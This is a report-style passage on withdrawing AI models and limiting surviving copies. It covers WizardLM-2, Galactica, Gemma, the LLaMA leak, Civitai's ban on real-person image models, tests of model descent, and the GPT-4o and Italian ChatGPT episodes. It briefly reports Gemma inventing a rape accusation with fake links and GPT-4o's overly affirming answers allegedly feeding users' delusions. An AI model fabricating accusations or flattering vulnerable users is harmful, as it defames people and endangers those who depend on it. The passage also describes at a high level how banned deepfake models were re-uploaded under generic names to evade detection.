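WizardLM was a Microsoft research group in Beijing. On 15 April 2024 it announced three open-weight models, WizardLM-2 8x22B, 70B and 7B. The group made the largest, which has 141 billion parameters, by fine-tuning an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. In the group's own tests, the largest model performed nearly as well as a recent version of OpenAI's GPT-4.

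Within hours of the release, the files disappeared from Hugging Face and GitHub. The group apologised on X on 16 April, in a post reproduced by Android Authority. It said it had not released a model for months, did not know the new release process, and had "accidentally missed" the toxicity test. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* quotes a report that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication. The board tested whether a model would do harmful things such as writing violent or disturbing content. That report dates the release to 16 April, a day after the group's announcement, so the exact number of hours is uncertain.

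The model was available for only a few hours, but 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had downloaded it and uploaded it again before Microsoft removed it. Hugging Face dates one of these reposts, by the user alpindale, to 16 April. The repost page, Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2 8x22B*, links to a copy of the 7B model but not to one of the 70B, which the group may never have uploaded. In July 2026 the page showed 9,808 downloads in a month, about 14 times as many as the largest Galactica model. This isn't a count of users, since one person or server can account for many downloads.

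Companies also kept the model available. OctoAI, which ran open-weight models for business customers, had already added WizardLM-2 to its service as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" and left it there. Another commercial host, Featherless, was still offering the repost in May 2026 (*WizardLM-2 8x22B*, 2024).

Withdrawing WizardLM-2 also drew attention to it. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* describes a surge of interest from Reddit users who wanted the model because they presumed it was toxic. The developers' honesty about the missing toxicity test may have contributed, since such an omission appeals to people who dislike refusals.

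#### What the missed test might have found

OctoAI had a testing company, Vijil, run 9,900 prompts through the model that same week. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 for avoiding toxic output, compared with 89.46 for the model it was based on and 92.93 for an older Mistral model tuned to follow instructions. The 92.93 looks wrong, because the older model scored at least 95.4 in every category. Weighting the category results by the number of prompts gives about 98.9 for WizardLM-2, 90.4 for its base model and 98.6 for the older one.

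OctoAI was offering the model to customers, so it had an interest in a good result. The prompts tested for insults, threats and sexual content, but not for help with a cyberattack. If the result is roughly right, though, Microsoft withdrew a model that was considerably less toxic than the model it was based on, and anyone could still download that base model.

#### Whether Microsoft restored it

The developers promised to run the toxicity test quickly and release the model again, according to Teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM-2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing*. Microsoft appears never to have done so. Hugging Face's *WizardLM Team* lists the group's ten models as of around the end of 2024. The latest update to any of them was in January, before WizardLM-2 existed. By June 2026, a second account, Hugging Face's *WizardLM*, had no public models.

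The group's leader announced in May 2025 that the team had left for the Chinese company Tencent (Wiggers, 2025, *Tencent hires WizardLM team, a Microsoft AI group with an odd history*). Microsoft declined to comment on the withdrawal when 404 Media asked. The model may have failed the test, or Microsoft may have seen little point in restoring a model that was already widely available.

### The two withdrawals compared

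| | Galactica | WizardLM-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Users found invented citations and other errors | The developers had missed a required test |
| Channel closed | Public demo | Official download pages |
| Speed | About two days | Hours |
| Official files | Stayed online | Removed, apparently for good |
| Other people's copies | Little need for them | Online within about a day |
| Licence | Non-commercial for the weights, Apache 2.0 for the code | Apache 2.0 for the largest model |

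Microsoft acted faster than Meta and tried to withdraw more, but Meta came closer to achieving its aim. Meta was worried about casual users who would believe what they read. Most of them were never going to install a language model, so closing the Galactica demo stopped nearly all of them. Microsoft wanted to keep everyone from using WizardLM-2 while it was untested, but by the time it acted, it could no longer prevent that.

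### Why an open licence weakens a recall

Copies would have survived in any case. The licence made it lawful to keep sharing them.

The repost of WizardLM-2's largest model carries the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that gives everyone who receives the files a permanent, irrevocable right under copyright to use, change and redistribute them. People who download a model under this licence keep these rights if the developer later withdraws it, and anyone who then gets a copy from them has the same rights. They must all follow the licence's conditions, such as including a copy of the licence when they share the files, but they can ignore a request to stop sharing.

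A hub that hosts Ana's copy is in a similar position. When Meta sent copyright notices about the leaked LLaMA weights, it could argue that it had never allowed the public to redistribute them. If Microsoft sent such a notice about WizardLM-2, Ana could point to the licence.

Microsoft could argue that the licence was never valid, because the researchers had no authority to release the model without the safety board's approval. That argument might work against someone who knew about the missed test when they downloaded the files, but it is much weaker against people who found the model on the group's official page and had no reason to doubt that the release was authorised.

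Galactica's weights carry a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-NC 4.0, that is also irrevocable. Meta could stop distributing the files, but people who already had them would keep their rights. But the licence covers only non-commercial use, and it ends for anyone who breaks its terms, so Meta could object to a company that sold access to Galactica. This matters for a very large model, which few people can use without a commercial host.

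A developer that wants the power to recall a model has to include it in the licence before release. Meta's licence for OPT-175B, another of its 2022 language models, provides for later amendments (ScanCode LicenseDB, *OPT-175B License 2022*). A stronger clause could require users to delete the model if the developer announces a serious safety fault. Hubs and commercial hosts would then have a clear legal reason to remove it. But criminals would ignore the clause, and honest companies might hesitate to build on a model that its developer could recall.

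Without such a clause, the developer can still ask users to delete the model. People who run it for ordinary purposes may well agree if the developer explains the fault and offers a repaired version. The WizardLM group explained only that it had missed a test, and it never supplied a replacement.

### Google and Gemma

Google made a narrower withdrawal on 31 October 2025, when it removed Gemma, its family of open-weight models, from AI Studio, its website where developers try out models. *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint* (Whitwam, 2025) reports that US senator Marsha Blackburn had published a letter to Google's chief executive hours earlier. Someone had asked Gemma whether Blackburn had ever been accused of rape. According to Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio*, the model invented an accusation by a state trooper during a campaign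 around 1998 and gave fake links as evidence. Blackburn called this defamation and demanded to know how Google would prevent it from happening again.

Google explained that non-developers had been using AI Studio to ask Gemma factual questions, which it was not meant for. The API stayed open, as Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) also reports. Copies already downloaded were unaffected.

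If Google was right about who was asking, the closure was reasonably well targeted, because developers are more likely to know that a small model can produce false claims than people who mistake AI Studio for a search engine. But removing Gemma from the website did not fix the model. A company could still build a chatbot on the API and give the same false answer to customers who didn't know which model was behind it. For Blackburn, the harm was the false accusation itself, and Google had closed only one of the places where people could encounter it.

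Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026 was not a retraction of this kind, because the US government had forced it.

### Checks that could have prevented the withdrawals

Galactica's developers tested the model before release. *Galactica* (2022) reports that it was less toxic than comparable models and less biased on most measures. The largest version answered only 26 per cent of questions correctly on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 21 and 19 per cent for two other large open models. The paper also says that a way of verifying output was critical for production use. The developers had most of the evidence they needed, but apparently had no rule that a bad enough result would delay the demo.

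A more useful check would have tested the demo itself, with its raised temperature and its filter. Someone could have asked it for 30 citations on a range of subjects and looked them all up in an afternoon. If, hypothetically, one citation in ten was false, a random sample of that size would contain at least one false citation about 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). Typing in a list of ordinary research topics would have exposed the problem with "AIDS" just as quickly.

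Ng suggested limited-access trials, which would have let a few hundred scientists find the errors before the public did. Taylor doubts that a better model would have helped, because many people distrusted Meta at the time. A better model may not have reduced the hostility, but if the trial had been private, Meta would have had no public demo to withdraw.

WizardLM-2's developers forgot a check that already existed, and they could forget another reminder or checklist too. It would be safer to block the upload technically until somebody on the safety board approves it, for instance by giving only the board the password to the publishing account. OctoAI had test results within days, so the delay would have been short. The developers could also have offered the model through an API before releasing the weights, as Z.AI later did with GLM-5.3.

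Gemma's fault is harder to catch. If a model makes a false accusation in one of every 1,000 answers about real people, testers would need about 3,000 random questions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one. They would do better to focus on dangerous cases by asking about crimes and scandals involving several hundred public figures, though they still could not check every name. Google could have avoided some of the trouble by deciding before the launch not to offer Gemma on a website where anyone could ask it anything.

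### Whether criticism discourages retractions

If developers expect abuse for withdrawing a model, they may keep quiet about the next fault. Their silence would matter most for faults that outsiders can't discover. Anyone could see that Galactica invented papers, but people outside Microsoft couldn't easily have known that the WizardLM group had skipped a test. The group could have left the files up, run the test late and said nothing.

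A self-interested developer will admit a fault if it expects to lose less by admitting it than by hiding it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it would lose 3 units of money and reputation by admitting the fault. If it hides the fault, it loses 10 units if discovered and nothing otherwise. With a 50 per cent chance of discovery, the average loss from hiding is 5, so the developer admits the fault. If public anger raises the loss from admission to 6, the developer does better to hide it. Protecting whistleblowers might raise the chance of discovery to 80 per cent, which would raise the average loss from hiding to 8 and make admission the better choice again. Critics can therefore be hard on developers who retract, provided that those who conceal faults can expect worse.

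The real cases only partly support the objection. After Galactica, Meta made researchers fill in a form to get its next model, Llama. When asked why, LeCun blamed the "vitriol" over Galactica, according to VentureBeat. So the criticism did change Meta's behaviour, but by making the company more careful about releasing models, which is roughly what Ng had wanted. The caution achieved little, because somebody leaked Llama's weights about a week later.

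Most of the anger over Galactica was also about its release, and came before Meta closed the demo. Ng praised the quick withdrawal. The statistics blog attacked LeCun for taking criticism badly, which Meta could have avoided without giving anything up.

Google gained less from its retraction. Three days after it removed Gemma from AI Studio, Blackburn accused the company of a long history of smearing conservatives in a press release, *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* (2025). Blackburn had a real grievance, and it would be unreasonable to expect someone in her position to thank Google for a partial remedy. A manager who overlooked this might conclude from the press release that withdrawing a model earns no goodwill.

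Critics can encourage honesty by judging developers less harshly for faults they report themselves than for faults others uncover. They can still insist that developers finish dealing with those faults. The WizardLM group owed the public a test result, and people who kept running copies of the model could have used it whether it was good or bad.

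## Finding and limiting the copies that remain

Microsoft removed WizardLM-2 within hours of releasing it, but several people had already saved copies. Anyone who withdraws a public model has very little time to prevent copies, because people with fast connections can download even a large model in under an hour.

### The time available

Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, so a model with 141 billion parameters, like the largest WizardLM-2, takes up 282 gigabytes (GB). A connection of one gigabit per second can download that in about 38 minutes, and a model with 7 billion parameters in about two minutes. Many home connections are much slower, but a rented server in a data centre usually isn't.

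Downloads become harder to contain when somebody reposts the files. If, for illustration, each downloader independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of reposting the model, the chance of at least one reposted copy after *n* downloads would be 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

| Downloads before removal | Chance of at least one mirror |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 139 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

GPT-4chan had more than 1,000 downloads in three days, an average of about 14 an hour. At that pace, the tenth download would come after about 43 minutes and the hundredth after about seven hours. The hub would have to act within the first hour to keep the chance of someone mirroring the model near 5 per cent.

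Real downloaders don't decide independently, because they read the same news and talk to each other. Suppose instead that one model in ten becomes notorious and 5 per cent of its downloaders repost it, while nobody reposts the other nine. The average chance per download is still 0.5 per cent, but the notorious model has a 40 per cent chance of a mirror after only ten downloads. A model that causes an emergency is likely to be notorious, so the table probably understates its risk of being mirrored. Signs of a coming removal, like the gate on GPT-4chan, can raise the chance further.

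Some sites also copy each other's listings without a downloader reposting them. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) collected 23,947 listings of image models made for purposes that the main hubs prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual images. In 41 per cent of cases, one site had taken the listing from another.

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers who applied for access. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that a link to the entire package appeared on 4chan a week later. The link used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who have a file send pieces of it directly to people who want it. No single company hosts such a file, so no company can delete it. The four models have 118 billion parameters in total and would take about half an hour to download on the fast connection.

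Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face as well, and Meta asked for their removal. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that at least one copy went offline. Delangue of Hugging Face also warned people not to upload the weights.

Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice on 20 March, about two and a half weeks after the leak. Meta complained about llama-dl, a project for downloading the model, and alleged that most of its forks (copies made by other GitHub users) infringed too. GitHub disabled the whole network of 403 repositories at once, which it could do because it records which project each fork came from.

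The affected user filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not protect the removed material. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* reports that GitHub restored it and that Meta apparently took no further legal action. Under its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, GitHub restores disputed content after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner goes to court. A developer that relies on copyright notices in an emergency therefore gains about two weeks, unless it is willing to sue over the unsettled question of whether copyright covers weights.

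Meta's notice had no effect on the BitTorrent copies. In June 2023, two US senators complained that the full model was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Many users of Civitai, a hub for image models, shared adapters that make a model produce pictures of one person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted over 34,000 models there with a "celebrity" label and almost 15 million downloads. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 depicted identifiable women. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, found a similar total of 33,804 adapters, about 15 per cent of the Civitai items they surveyed.

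In May 2025, Civitai banned models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes the ban to pressure from payment processors and new legislation. Civitai gave uploaders a short period before removing their models. Its users had begun organising an archive earlier that month, when the company first hinted at changes. Hundreds joined a Discord channel, where they shared software for moving models to Hugging Face in batches.

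Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. By July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, or about one in ten. The share that survived is probably higher, because that count leaves out other sites and private copies.

The re-uploaders gave the models names like "LORA" or "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. Users had to use a separate website that matched the files to their old names. The reporter could find them because Wagner and Cetinic had kept a spreadsheet of the deleted models and their hashes.

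Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. It told Transformer, for the article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, that its team was always working to identify content that broke its rules, and invited people to report more. After Transformer sent it a list of web addresses, the company removed only some of the models. It had not banned the most prolific uploaders by 24 July, and Transformer quickly found many more deepfake models on their accounts.

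Wang, Xu and Lin traced 3,820 archived files to 424 Hugging Face accounts, few enough that ten reviewers spending 15 minutes on each account could check them all in about 11 hours. Waiting for visitors to report the files would probably have worked less well, because 62 per cent of the repositories holding them had no description that might prompt a report.

Banned models were still easy to get a year later. In May 2026, one archive listed 8,318 harmful image models, of which Civitai had removed 997, or 12 per cent. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examines a 4chan board where people exchange fake sexual images of real people. Of the sexual models that users shared there through one archive, 63 per cent had disappeared from their original site at least once. This share is probably higher because people mainly need an archive for models they can't get elsewhere. Cui and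 colleagues withhold the archive's name to avoid sending it visitors, and public warnings about a dangerous model should leave out such names for the same reason.

### How to find a copy

#### Exact hashes

A hash search finds exact copies even if they have been renamed. *ZipLLM* (2025) compared the hashes of 5.6 million model files on Hugging Face and found about 1.18 million exact duplicates. About a third of all repositories contained at least one, so a hash search should catch many careless reposts.

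A search for matching hashes misses compressed copies. Compression stores each weight less precisely, so 0.1274 might become 0.13. The model still works nearly as well, but its hash changes. Further training also changes the hash because it shifts many weights slightly. People usually compress or further train a model for ordinary reasons, not to hide a copy. Compressing each weight to four bits, for example, shrinks the 282 GB model to about 71 GB.

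A hub can catch some altered copies by hashing each block of weights separately, since *ZipLLM* found that related models often share whole blocks. This works if someone has retrained only part of a model, but not if they have compressed all of it.

Wang, Xu and Lin recommend that hubs share the hashes of models they have removed. Hubs should probably share them privately, because anyone with a hash can enter it on the Civitai archivists' website and get links to the surviving copies.

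#### Family trees

Staff can find some altered copies by searching for uploads that name the original as their parent model. A popular model may have many descendants. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found 17,500 models connected to Mistral-7B.

Fewer than 30 per cent of models on the hub list a parent model, and the hub doesn't verify the listings. The gaps compound with each generation. If 30 per cent of uploaders list the parent, each deciding independently, staff can use the listings to trace only 9 per cent of models two generations down back to the original.

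Model descriptions may also help identify copies. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that models in the same family have more similar descriptions and tags than models paired at random. This similarity is little help when an uploader gives a file a generic name, such as "Test model", and writes nothing else.

#### Tests of descent

Staff can also check a model's weights for evidence of its origin. Developers start training a new model from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with their internal units in unrelated orders. A fine-tuned copy keeps the original order, so its tenth unit, for example, still resembles the original's tenth unit.

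Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) built a test on this principle in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. It pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the two orders agree more than they would by chance. Among 21 models of the same design, it identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained further on 750 billion tokens (small pieces of text), more than a third of the number used in its parent's original training. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral AI, descends from Meta's Llama 2.

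An uploader can defeat this test by shuffling the units, which doesn't change the model's answers, so Zhu and colleagues made a second version. In many language models, each unit has two sets of weights that work together, and anyone who shuffles one set has to shuffle the other in the same way. The second test matches the two models' units twice, once using each set, and checks whether the matches agree. It still worked when the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch, but it can't give an exact probability of error.

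In an emergency, a hub would need to compare one dangerous model with a great many others. The tool in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reduces this work by reading only a sample of each model's weights. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it reads 100 to 300 MB instead of about 15 GB and takes about two minutes. It identified the right parent for all 13 derived models in its main test and made no false matches in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. It can also recognise many compressed copies. On one of its measures, a four-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model.

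The test found no false matches in 107 comparisons, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. Hugging Face hosts about 2.9 million repositories. Checking them all at two minutes each would take 1,000 computers about four days and could produce as many as 87,000 false matches. It would be better to start with models uploaded since the dangerous one came out. Horwitz and colleagues put the site's growth at over 100,000 models a month, or about 3,300 a day. Five computers could keep up with that, and staff would have at most about 100 false matches a day to review.

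Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can also estimate how much each source model contributed to a merged model. One developer had published the proportions of three models in a merge as 36, 34 and 30 per cent, and the tool estimated 37, 35 and 29. This was possible only because the researchers had specified which models to consider.

Heavy retraining can make these comparisons less reliable. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested several methods on fine-tuned versions of Llama 2. Two methods that compare weights, including one that *modelDNA* partly relies on, gave clearly lower scores for some versions. The paper's own method gave all of them scores close to the maximum, but it dates only from October 2026.

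Sometimes the searcher can't get the weights. A company might offer a withdrawn model through an API under another name, as OctoAI did with WizardLM-2. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that works without the weights. It gives two models the same random prompts, counts how often both continue with the same token, and checks whether they agree more often than unrelated models do. On benchmarks with over 600 models, 90 to 95 per cent of the test's positive results were right, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models. The models in the benchmarks had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than many dangerous models would have. The researchers also did not design the test to catch someone who disguises a model's answers.

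Other methods use different traces:

- *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order in which the original model saw its training data. The developer can use it to test a suspicious text as well as a suspicious model, which might help connect a harmful document to a leaked model. It needs either a lot of text or the retraining of several models, so it is better suited to an investigation than to the first night.
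- *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses patterns connected with a model's refusals. Across 76 derivative models, it worked best on compressed copies. It may be less dependable in an emergency, because people often modify a model precisely to remove its refusals.

Tests that compare weights can't detect distillation, since a model trained on another model's answers has its own weights. A match also doesn't prove that a copy is dangerous, because the developer's repaired version descends from the faulty model too. Staff still have to test how each copy behaves before removing it.

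### Copies running outside the hubs

Many copies are on people's own computers rather than on a hub. People can run open-weight models there with Ollama, a free program. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. Researchers can count the open installations by scanning for them.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 such computers in 130 countries over 293 days. The scans detected 36 per cent of them only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the observed activity.

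AI Productivity's *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* (2026) reports roughly 25,000 exposed servers in April 2026. Another team counted 1,139 seven months earlier. The number of servers may not have grown that much. The counts could differ because the researchers searched in different ways, and a total collected over 293 days will be larger than a count taken at one time.

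These figures leave out people who kept the default setting, who are probably the large majority, and they count computers rather than use. But they show that a great deal of use continues that hubs cannot monitor. Searching for the original file's hash would miss most of these copies, because 72 per cent of the model formats SentinelLABS recorded used four-bit compression, which changes the hash.

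About 32 per cent of the open computers belonged to the largest cloud companies, which could contact the customers responsible or switch off the machines. Another 32 per cent were on telecom and residential networks, where a security team may have no contractual or legal power to act. SentinelLABS could not classify the network behind 16 to 19 per cent, depending on the method. It concludes that nobody could turn off all the computers centrally.

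Commercial services are easier to reach. Wang, Xu and Lin found 3,930 entries for harmful image models at two companies that run models for customers through an API. When such a company removes a model, its customers lose access immediately unless they also have the files. In an emergency, calling these companies may achieve more than removing another mirror.

### What removal still achieves

Removing copies makes a model harder to find. After Civitai's ban, people who wanted a model of a particular person could no longer just search for the name on a popular site. They had to know about the archive and trust a file with a meaningless name. That probably put off many casual users, though nobody has measured how many. The archive's harmful models averaged about 23,000 downloads each, compared with 1,500 on Civitai, but this comparison is inconclusive because people may be more likely to archive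 popular models and the totals may include downloads from before the ban.

Hardware needs limit who can run large models more than small ones. Without compression, the 282 GB model needs at least four data-centre chips with 80 GB of memory each, so most people still depend on a supplier that can refuse them. A compressed 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 4 GB and runs on an ordinary laptop, so anyone who has saved a copy can run it without a supplier. The most common size on the open Ollama servers was 8 to 14 billion parameters. Removal is therefore more useful for very large models, as long as the hosting companies cooperate.

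However, casual users may not need their own copy of the model. On the 4chan board, people without the skill or equipment posted photographs and asked others to make fake sexual images from them. Over 41 days, Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 such images and videos, and one producer made 780. Taking a model away from the people making requests would have changed little while the producers still had it.

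Civitai's ban also covered only one way of making such images. Producers on the board could instead use a general-purpose model and a single photograph of a person, without an adapter for that person. More than half of the images and videos depicted people who were not celebrities. The ban made it harder to get a ready-made model of a famous actress, but it did much less to protect a producer's classmate or colleague.

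Removal is least effective against capable actors, such as a government agency or an organised criminal group. They need only one copy and may download it in the first hour. They can also afford the hardware, and they have the skill to disguise a modified version from tests that check whether a model derives from the original.

Suppose that 10,000 people want to misuse a model and ten of them are capable actors. Each of the others would do one unit of harm, and removing the public copies stops 95 per cent of them but none of the ten. The share of total harm prevented then depends on how much harm each capable actor does.

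| Harm done by each capable actor | Total harm before removal | Total harm after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 10,090 | 600 | 94% |
| 100 units | 10,990 | 1,500 | 86% |
| 1,000 units | 19,990 | 10,500 | 47% |
| 10,000 units | 109,990 | 100,500 | 9% |

Removal stops the same people in every row, so a hub that counts only the users it has stopped would report the same success for each. The first two rows may better fit fake sexual images, where many ordinary people each do serious harm. An attack on a water supply is closer to the last row, because one competent group could do most of the damage. Even the first row assumes that the ten keep the model to themselves. If one of them takes requests, as the producers on 4chan did, many of the people the removal stopped can still get what they wanted.

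## Checking the effect, repairing the damage and reopening

Staff who close a channel soon know how many requests they have refused. They need longer to find out whether people are doing less harm, what else the closure has broken, and when they can safely reopen.

### Whether harm has fallen

A channel that looks closed may be open again within hours, because paused jobs resume and customers' software switches to another region. A provider could therefore keep sending test requests to every endpoint, including each reseller's, until the emergency is over. The requests should come from ordinary customer accounts, since staff accounts may have different permissions.

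Staff also need to compare misuse before and after the closure, both on their own service and elsewhere. Suppose people send AI models 1,000 harmful requests a day. A developer restricts its API to customers it already knows, but some harmful requests still arrive through stolen keys.

| Where people send harmful requests | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's API | 600 | 120 | −80% |
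| A cloud reseller | 250 | 370 | +48% |
| Another company's model | 150 | 210 | +40% |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | −30% |

If the developer used only its own logs, it would report an 80 per cent fall in misuse. If the reseller shares its figures, the fall across the two companies is 42 per cent. Calculating the total fall, which is 30 per cent, also requires the competitor's figures. Of the 480 daily requests that left the API, 180 have reappeared elsewhere.

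The other 300 requests do not appear in anyone's logs. Some of the people who sent them may have given up, but others may be running an open-weight model at home. If 100 of the missing requests went to open-weight models, the real fall in misuse is 20 per cent. If all 300 did, the closure has moved the misuse without reducing it. The developer can therefore say only that misuse has fallen by between 0 and 30 per cent.

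To narrow that range, staff need evidence that doesn't come from AI providers, such as attack reports from water companies or complaints from victims. This evidence arrives slowly and is often sparse. A drop from 20 reported attacks a week to 14 would match a 30 per cent fall, but numbers that small often vary that much by chance.

Misuse may also fall for reasons unrelated to the closure. AI developers tend to act when misuse is at a peak, and peaks usually pass. Researchers who studied Italy's restriction of ChatGPT in 2023 had a similar problem, because the ban began a week before Easter, when people work less anyway. They compared the change among software developers in Italy with that in other European countries on the same dates, and attributed only the difference to the ban. Similarly, if misuse falls by 30 per cent where a closure applies and by 10 per cent where it doesn't, the closure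 accounts for about 20 percentage points of the fall.

A provider can use a comparison group to measure a suspension's effect only if the people shut out can't join that group. A competitor's service would be a poor choice because the suspension increases misuse there. The provider could get a better comparison afterwards by reopening in one region first and in the others a week later.

### What a closure costs ordinary users

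The Italian studies mainly examined the harm to legitimate users, and their estimates differ a lot. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported, while the ban was still in force, that developers with an employer or other affiliation became about 50 per cent less likely to release software in the first two working days. The paper that replaced it, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), covered more than 36,000 developers and found no significant effect on overall output in the first four working days. Developers resolved fewer reported problems, while the less experienced ones produced slightly more.

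*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 developers for four months instead of a few days. It found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4 per cent and the learning of new programming languages by 8.4 per cent. The harm may therefore take longer than a few days to appear. A provider should decide before a closure which harms it will measure and for how long, because it could otherwise pick whichever result it likes.

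Even the 6.4 per cent figure may understate the effect of a wider closure, because developers in Italy could still use GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a sudden jump in searches for VPNs and in the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Many employers forbid these tools on their networks, so the ban may have been harder on people who followed their employer's rules than on private users who wanted to get around it.

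#### Software that depended on a page

Averages can hide severe damage to a few users, as happened when the AI company Runway removed the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024. The model's training data came from LAION-5B, a collection of links to web images. Stanford University researchers had found images of child sexual abuse in the collection. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) quotes their recommendation that companies stop distributing models trained on LAION-5B "where feasible".

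Runway did not explain the removal. On its Hugging Face profile, it wrote only that it no longer maintained an organisation there. *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), an opinion article in IEEE Spectrum, suggests that its authors' questions prompted the removal, but this is their inference. People had downloaded the model more than six million times in the previous month.

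The removal broke software that ran other models. Diffusers, a popular library for image models, can load a model from a single file of weights. Such a file doesn't fully describe how the model's parts fit together, so Diffusers looked up the missing settings on Runway's page. Nair, a developer working on a repair, said loading still worked for people who had a saved copy of the page's files. Everyone else had to point the software to another model with the same design. Users later had the same problem when a page for Stable Diffusion 2.1 became unavailable, according to the forum thread *ControlNetModel.from_single_file problem*.

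Other software that requested Runway's model by name needed a new address. A Hugging Face employee, hysts, updated the address in one application in *Change model repo id*. The user aki0327 couldn't download the model because the page for accepting its licence was gone, and another user recommended a copy with the same content. The model also remained available on Civitai. *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, by ZXC172, links to a Hugging Face copy of Runway's file with an identical hash.

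Runway's removal of the model therefore caused a good deal of disruption but did little to keep anyone from getting it. Runway could have avoided much of this disruption by deleting the weights but leaving the page and its small settings files in place. Keeping the page would also have stopped anyone else from taking over its name.

#### Pressure to reverse

OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT was an ordinary product decision, but it shows how quickly users can pressure a company into restoring a model. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o and several other models from the app without a notice period. GPT-4o remained available through the API. Willison (2025) reports in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised about a day later to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users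 had it back, and VentureBeat quotes Altman promising "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

Some of the complaints were practical. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of 1,482 posts from the campaign to save GPT-4o, quotes a user who called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". About 27 per cent of the posts expressed a personal attachment to the model, for instance as a companion. The campaign also objected to the pace of the change and to the replacements, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026).

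A developer can meet the practical complaints with notice and a good replacement. Users' attachment to the model is harder to address, because it may be part of the fault. Just before it removed GPT-4o, OpenAI admitted that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) describes eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming answers contributed to suicides and mental health crises. If a developer urgently withdraws a model for a fault like this, some of the people asking for it back may be those it was harming. They will need support during the change, but restoring the model would put them back at risk.

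OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January 2026 that it would again remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, on 13 February, and this time it did not reverse the removal. The 15 days' notice may have helped, as may the six months users had already had to find alternatives.

### When to reopen

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, ten days after a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante also doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis for training on personal data, and objected that the service did not check users' ages. OpenAI suspended access in Italy.

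On 12 April the authority published its terms for lifting the order. The Garante's *ChatGPT* lists what OpenAI had to do by 30 April:

- publish a clear notice about how it used personal data, and show it to Italian users before they registered or when they first returned
- ask users to declare their age, and turn away those under 18
- stop citing a contract with users as its legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or legitimate interest instead
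- give people ways to correct or erase false information about themselves, and to object to the use of their data

Chan (2023) reported in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands* that the service returned on 28 April, about four weeks after the order. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* describes the changes OpenAI had made, including an online objection form and a "welcome back" page with links to the new notices.

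The Garante let ChatGPT return once the urgent reasons for the restriction had gone, and continued investigating OpenAI's conduct afterwards. Reopening on that basis is sensible in other emergencies too, since a full investigation can take years and a closure that lasts as long becomes a punishment. The published list also let OpenAI work towards a known target.

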